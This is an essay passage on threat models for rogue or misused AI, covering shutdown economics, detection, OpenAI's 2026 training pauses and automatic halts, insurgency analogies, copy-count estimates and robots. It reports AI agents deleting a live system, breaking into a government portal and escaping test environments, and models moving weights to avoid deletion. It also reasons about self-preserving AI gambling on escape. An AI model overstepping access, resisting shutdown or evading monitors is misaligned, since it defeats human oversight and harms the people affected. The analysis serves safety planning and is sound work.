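Gruetzemacher argues that backup supplies of food, medicine and power would make leaders more willing to order a necessary shutdown. Let *q* be the probability that an AI will cause a disaster if left alone, *L* the loss from that disaster, *e* the probability that a shutdown would prevent it, and *C* the harm the shutdown would do. Ordering the shutdown is worthwhile when

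*q* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Suppose *L* is 1,000, *q* is 5 per cent and *e* is one half. The left-hand side is then 25. A shutdown would not be worthwhile if it did 40 units of harm, but it would be if better preparation reduced the harm to 20. Vermeer's doubts about drastic measures imply a low *e*, which weakens the case for such measures even when the threat is serious.

At a *q* of 5 per cent, 19 out of 20 such alarms would be false. Each shutdown might be justified by what officials knew at the time, but people would mostly remember the unnecessary ones. Good backups would limit the harm from unnecessary shutdowns too, which is a strong reason to build them even if a rogue AI never appears.

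Preparation could also limit what the AI can do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, point out that even a superintelligent system would be subject to the limits of physics and computation. Gruetzemacher builds on their work by proposing safeguards such as manual shut-offs for energy systems. An AI that couldn't defeat a shut-off might have to persuade someone not to use it, which would give that person a chance to report the AI.

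### Detection from public signals

The exercise began with 26 deaths, so its players did not have to discover that something was wrong. An AI that drew less attention could do a lot before anyone looked for it. *Signals in the Noise* examines whether independent researchers could detect such an AI from public information. It draws on interviews with 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and open-source investigation, and lists 12 kinds of evidence. The most promising include conversations with AI systems that users have published, unexpected connections between computer systems, and differences between what an AI tells its operators and what it does.

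The paper gives priority to AI agents that organisations have deployed legitimately but that go beyond their intended role, since this requires no new capability. In its example, a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The interviews also suggested that people check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, so the mistakes of successful agents may go unnoticed longest.

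The paper finds that public evidence can reveal anomalies but isn't enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Many of the most useful records belong to AI developers and cloud providers. Advanced AI systems mostly run on a few cloud companies' hardware, so those companies are well placed to notice something odd. Outsiders would see much less of a system running entirely on private machines.

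According to the paper, dated 23 June 2026, no confirmed incident was available for testing these methods. OpenAI's agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal four days earlier. The evidence was in OpenAI's own records, so public monitoring might have missed the break-in.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Companies have so far handled most of the response to real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, remained on hold.

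OpenAI also introduced new monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Unless a rule applies to every developer, a company that adopts such precautions may be at a disadvantage to competitors that do not.

The next escape came on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI's safety case, its evidence-based argument that the training was safe, included the assumption that "the model could not access the live internet", according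 to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. Before resuming, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It later announced that frontier models would no longer have live internet access during training.

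In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from research to public release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work now stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The company designed the system to keep working when others fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself. Control Room directly addresses the September failure and is a good example of the circuit-breakers Gruetzemacher recommends.

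The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to intervene, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem or decide what to do. If detection took 15 minutes again and the decision were immediate, the model would run for just under 16 minutes instead of about two and three quarter hours. Even so, 15 minutes could be enough for a fast system to do harm. Control Room also works only on OpenAI's research infrastructure, so it could not stop a copy running on someone else's computers. To stop that copy, a government would need the owner's cooperation or the legal power to compel it.

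### What governments knew

Governments played a much smaller part in these events. In August, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. A legal power to stop an AI system is useful only if officials know there is something to stop. The Australian government did not learn of the June breach until September, when OpenAI told it.

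At least 29 days of that delay came after OpenAI had recorded the incident internally. A strict deadline for telling affected governments could have removed most of that time. Stix and colleagues note that California already includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should report. But a report to Californian officials would not by itself have warned Australia.

For the rest of the delay, up to 54 days, OpenAI had not noticed what its own agent had done. No reporting deadline could have shortened that period, and a 35-second halt would have made no difference, because the agent had already finished by the time OpenAI found the breach in its records of past runs.

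## Where an AI adversary differs from a human one

Police and intelligence services have learned what to expect from hostile groups by studying people. *Signals in the Noise* points out that the standard methods for profiling such groups assume human motives, human speed and human limits on thinking and organisation. The findings on insurgents and terrorists also depend on assumptions about people, and five of those are doubtful for AI.

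| Assumption about the adversary | Finding that rests on it | Effect for misused AI | Effect for rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs a sympathetic population | Informers expose new groups, and unpopular governments lose more often | Mostly holds, though the group may need fewer people. Slightly helps the adversary | Fails. The AI is harder to find but can't lead a popular revolt. Helps both sides |
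| Its members fear death and prison | Risk deters most attempts, and coup plotters wait for good odds | Mostly holds. Little change | May fail. The AI is harder to deter but may act too early. Helps both sides |
| It grows by recruiting | Larger groups do more but are easier to expose | Partly fails. Helps the adversary | Mostly fails, because copies replace recruits. Helps the adversary |
| Its members tire and defect | Many groups splinter, or lose ground when allies change sides | Holds for the people but not the software. Slightly helps the adversary | Mostly fails. Helps the adversary |
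| It has political aims that a state can grant | A settlement is the most common end for a terrorist group | Holds for groups with real demands. Little change | May fail. The AI wins no concessions and the state can't make peace. Hurts both sides |

### Sympathisers and informers

A group that uses AI may need fewer accomplices, but people who know its members may still report them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that AI could also make it easier for non-state groups to coordinate with each other, but a group that works with more outsiders gives more people the chance to betray it.

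A rogue AI does not live among a local population, as many insurgents do. *Signals in the Noise* notes that investigators would have no ideology, associates or communications network to trace. They would instead have to work from which company built the AI, how the company trained it and where it was running when it escaped. This evidence becomes less useful as the AI moves to hardware unconnected to its developer.

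People who use AI products can also act as informers. *Signals in the Noise* describes a project in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 chatbot conversations that users had made public. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, or about one in 260 conversations. The monthly number rose almost fivefold over that period. People tend to publish strange conversations, and part of the rise may reflect wider use of AI. Still, unlike civilians in a war zone, these users had no reason to fear revenge. An escaped system that never talked to the public would not appear in this data.

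A rogue AI also has no population behind it, which limits what it can win. The governments that insurgents defeated were mostly unpopular, and the insurgents could offer people an alternative. Few people would choose to be ruled by a rogue AI, however much they disliked their leaders. The AI might help human rebels take power, but it would then depend on them.

### Death, prison and long shots

Most people who hate their government never take up arms, partly because they could die or go to prison. People who misuse AI face the same risks, although some may think that AI makes them harder to catch. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* treats the number of attempts as one of three factors that determine the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. Even a small loss of fear could therefore increase the expected harm by leading more people to try, although each attempt would be no more likely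 to succeed.

The threat of punishment may have no effect on a rogue AI. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) explain that deterrence requires an opponent that perceives a threat, weighs the costs and changes its behaviour. They doubt that sanctions, legal liability or even force would work on a system that could copy itself and had secured its own computing power. Their argument is strongest for an AI that has already spread, because one that exists only on a single company's servers can still lose everything.

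An AI system might also act too early. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a system that is motivated by self-preservation and expects its developer to delete it could reasonably act on a small chance of success. Suppose success is worth 1 and deletion or prison 0. A human plotter who values an ordinary life at 0.5 should wait until the chance of success exceeds 50 per cent. A system that faces certain deletion gains nothing by waiting, so any chance above zero is worth taking. Attempts by rogue AIs might therefore be much more frequent than coup attempts and much less successful.

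A series of failed attempts would give governments warnings that a patient adversary would not. But if each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeded would be 87 per cent. The real figure could be lower, because defenders would learn from each failure and similar models would tend to fail in similar ways. It could be higher, because each new generation of models is more capable.

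The calculation assumes that AI systems behave as if they wanted to survive. *Signals in the Noise* cites tests in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to prevent its deletion. But it also reports criticism that AI safety researchers use words for mental states that go beyond their evidence, as researchers on ape language did in the 1970s. A threat model can leave open whether a system fears anything, but it must include an estimate of how often the system resists shutdown and in what circumstances. If systems do tend to resist shutdown, a credible promise to store a retired model's weights, rather than delete them, might reduce the incentive to gamble.

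### Growth, fatigue and settlement

An AI adversary can grow by running more copies of itself instead of recruiting people who might inform on it. *Signals in the Noise* points out that the added capability may help it acquire more computing power. Growing this way would help most at the beginning, when human groups are weakest. But hardware limits that growth, and copies don't bring the local support that a large insurgent movement has.

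Human groups also wear out, and many splinter. AI agents that work for a human group don't get tired, but the people directing them do, and any of those people might go to the police. A rogue AI may have nobody directing it. A copy on a forgotten disk can also wait for years without food or pay, although it would fall further behind newer models. The people looking for it might tire first, and a government that had paid for strict precautions for five years without an attack would come under pressure to relax them.

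People who misuse AI can still reach a political settlement with a government, unless they are nihilists who want nothing it could give. A rogue AI lacks credible demands, which makes it poor at extortion but also leaves the state with only detection and force. Even an AI that wanted only to keep running would be hard to settle with, because a government that gave it hardware could not easily check that it had stopped operating elsewhere.

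### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Evidence from insurgency and terrorism does not establish how powerful an AI adversary could become. In the Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat all of humanity through numbers alone. He supposes that people keep building AI systems with human-like research and planning skills, and that these systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. He leaves their reasons for doing so to other essays.

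The number of copies comes from the difference between the computing needed to train a system and the computing needed to run it. Karnofsky adapts figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that a human-level system arrives in about 2036, takes 10^30 operations to train and uses 10^14 operations per second when running. The computing that trained it could then pay for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work

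The developer could run about 300 million copies of the AI for a year each, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could find ways to use it more efficiently. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

The estimate depends heavily on how much computing it takes to train a system. If a system took a thousandth as much computing to train and the same amount to run, the same method would give 300,000 copies. An escaped system would also have far less hardware than its developer, so it could run far fewer copies. Karnofsky's argument is therefore mainly about a mass defection by AI systems already in use, which would be more like a coup than an insurgency.

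His replies to objections fit that reading. He expects some warning signs, but notes that people in revolutions and civil wars can quickly start fighting once they see a chance to succeed together. He answers the objection that AI systems lack bodies by saying that they could recruit people and operate machines remotely. He also asks how worried we would be if a vast, growing population of skilled people on another planet were trying to destroy civilisation using only the internet.

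The argument is weakest where it assumes that AIs would coordinate. Karnofsky argues that AI systems spread across many companies and governments would not keep each other in check if their goals differed from people's and they were willing to work together against humans. But systems from rival developers could also have goals incompatible with each other's, and they would have the same difficulty trusting each other as terrorist groups from different conflicts. Copies of one model are a more plausible coalition, as are models whose developers used such similar training that they share the same flaws.

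### Does intelligence bring power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that greater intelligence would not by itself let AI overpower people. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but they think people can prevent that capability from turning into dangerous power.

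Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the protection to come from the ordinary way organisations adopt technology, in which a system has to prove reliable at minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it could take over the world's resources. They regard deception, where a system behaves well only until it has power, as an engineering problem, and one that AI can help to solve by detecting such behaviour. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

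The incidents at OpenAI in 2026 weaken this argument. Nobody had given the agent that entered the Medicare portal authority over anything in Australia, so a capable system can apparently gain access that its owners never gave it. But the agent seems to have gained little lasting power, and OpenAI later paused its work and strengthened its controls after other escapes, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. They also exclude military AI, where a state might give a system a great deal of power at once.

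*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that intelligence can obtain power. The most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but they can hire physicists, and an AI could hire both people and other AIs. The essay also criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people assisted by AI. The claim is true almost by definition, because any improvement in the AI also improves the team, so the more important question is whether the person still contributes. People working with computers were once thought to be stronger at chess than computers alone, but according to the essay, they stopped adding anything in about 2013.

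Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as unusual because it rewards speed. They think that in many other tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that these predictions are already false or soon will be. It cites protein structure prediction, where people had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent.

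AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so human performance was not close to the limit in mathematics either. But someone can check whether a proof or a predicted protein structure is right, whereas a government's reaction to an attack depends on chance and on other people's decisions. Success in mathematics is therefore much weaker evidence that an AI could plan a political campaign. The prediction about persuasion is also hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that one well-known set of experiments asked people to give up no more than a £20 bonus.

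Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is the most useful part of their argument for a threat model, because applying it requires specifying what money, machines, people or official authority a system can reach. The rebuttal is a good reason not to assume that a system will have only what its owners meant to give it.

### AI against AI

A rogue AI would be much more dangerous to people who had no other AI to help them. Karnofsky makes the related point that in a world with few AI systems, a single one could make many copies of itself with little competition for server space. Shutting down every AI system might stop most copies of a rogue one, but it would also deprive defenders of their best tools for finding the rest.

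*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) describes a condition under which people with AI would keep their advantage. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain about as much. The people would need aligned AI systems, which pursue their users' aims, to carry it out. If the assumption held, a rogue AI that began with 1 per cent of the world's resources should end up with roughly 1 per cent of the influence.

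Christiano presents this as an assumption one might make for the sake of argument, and worries about several ways it could fail. For example, people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because they believed at the time that it was a good idea.

Wei Dai raised what may be the most serious objection in a comment on the post. An AI that accepts human correction, unlike a rogue AI, has to respect people's mistakes, including their failure to understand a complicated strategy. A government might therefore reject the one plan that would have worked because it didn't understand it.

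Christiano replied that people would not have to approve every move. They could tell the AI to acquire resources and keep them under human control. The AI would judge which resources were useful with as much knowledge as its unaligned rivals had. Wei Dai suspected that this relied on two different ideas of obedience. An AI that follows narrow instructions is easier to keep safe, but an AI needs broad ones to compete. The exchange did not resolve this dilemma, which any state that puts AI in charge of its defences also faces.

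The law would also make defense harder. As *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out, a defensive AI answers to people or companies that must obey the law and could be liable for what it did. If it found a copy of a rogue AI on a foreign hospital's computers, it could not simply break in and delete the copy. Governments could change some of these laws in advance, but few would want defensive AIs to operate on other countries' networks without permission.

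Copying also fails when the two sides want different things. A rogue AI might threaten to destroy a city it had no use for. The city's residents could gain nothing by making the same threat, even if they had a hundred times the AI's resources. Another problem is that defence can be harder than attack. Suppose a country has 1,000 essential systems and its AI makes each of them 99.9 per cent likely to withstand an attack. If the risks are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will fail. The defenders could learn to attack just as well without making any of those systems safer.

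Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs and the defenders may lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global cooperation or a more resilient society would be enough, and suggests that only extreme measures might work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI.

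This is convincing only if a single failure would be disastrous. In the example above, one failed system out of 1,000 might mean a few days without power in one district. If one failure could release a deadly disease, a 99.9 per cent success rate would be far too low. Whether defensive AI is adequate therefore depends on the kind of attack at least as much as on the number of AI systems on each side.

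### Unreleased models and open ones

Defenders have an advantage that counterinsurgents rarely had, because the most capable systems appear first inside a few large companies. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public, did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

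Generous and colleagues had predicted such discoveries a year earlier. They estimated that a small team of mathematicians might spend about $1 million on each promising new idea in code-breaking, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, an AI's idea could be 3 million times less likely to work and still be better value. This comparison applies only to problems where answers are cheap to check.

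The episode shows how a lead can protect people, because defenders learned of the danger while there was still time to replace the weak algorithms. But two companies made such discoveries at about the same time, so others may soon make them too. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the leading companies' models.

That gap matters only relative to how long repairs take. If an organisation takes *D* months to fix a flaw, and open-weight models can find it *G* months after the leading companies do, attackers with open-weight models have *D* − *G* months to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish their switch to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, at most seven months after the announcement. If *G* were six months, they would be exposed for no more than a month, while an organisation that took three years would be exposed for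 two and a half years. Governments are often slow. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade.

Keeping models closed would lengthen *G*, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that it would keep good tools from defenders, while determined attackers could train their own. They prefer to strengthen defences outside the model, such as email filters against fraud, and to let defenders use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Generous and colleagues are also sceptical of restrictions, because safeguards inside models are easy to defeat and the United States cannot control what other countries release. In late 2025 they judged that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups threaten a nation's survival, but warned that this might reflect only the technology of the time. AI systems have since become far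 better at attacking computer networks.

The companies' lead is less useful against a rogue AI, which could come from the same unreleased models. If the most capable model in the world escaped, everyone except its developer would have to respond with weaker tools. A company's model also doesn't automatically help the state. Generous and colleagues say the US government had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence tasks, mainly because of unsuitable computing infrastructure and slow purchasing rules. Governments would need working arrangements with the developers before an escape.

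### Robots as physical reach

Robots could free an AI adversary from relying on people for physical tasks. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. They count self-driving cars, drones and household machines as robots, along with humanoids.

The danger from a hacked robot depends on what the robot can do. A robot vacuum cleaner can do very little, while a humanoid robot can do many of the things a person can. Vermeer and colleagues are most worried about robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and run a highly capable AI on board. They think an individual using such robots could cause a mass-casualty event, an organised group could cause several, and a hostile state could cause something close to general war. They put a rogue AI in the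 same class as a state because it might exploit one flaw shared by many machines.

RAND cites an ABI Research forecast that 2.8 million mobile robots will ship in 2030. If an adversary controlled one in a thousand of them, it would have 2,800 machines, about 16 times the number of people investigators have identified in Russia's sabotage campaign. This comparison overstates the adversary's advantage, because many mobile robots work inside warehouses and could do little outside. Their owners would also notice if they disappeared or misbehaved. A robot is easier to command than a hired stranger, but it needs charging and can break down where no one will repair it.

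Relying on robots for repairs could also slow a society's recovery from an attack by a hostile AI. Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, there might be too few trained people to do it after an attack had destroyed public trust in the machines. Reliable robots might still speed up repairs in every other kind of emergency, such as a storm.

Dangerous combinations of robot abilities would be difficult to ban because they are also the most useful. Vermeer and colleagues found few restrictions, if any, that would reduce the risk everywhere without economic harm, and inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. The researchers recommend designing robots for safety from the start and giving each one only the abilities its job requires. They would ban armed, generally capable robots from all civilian use, and keep even simple robots out of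 places such as military command centres.

The paper concerns a future in which AGI controls large numbers of versatile robots, and it does not estimate how likely that is. It also says that existing security practices could control most of the risks if properly applied. For now, the shortage of suitable robots limits what a rogue AI could do. That limit could weaken without any improvement in AI, so anyone whose threat model relies on it should track how many general-purpose robots are in use and how many share the same software.
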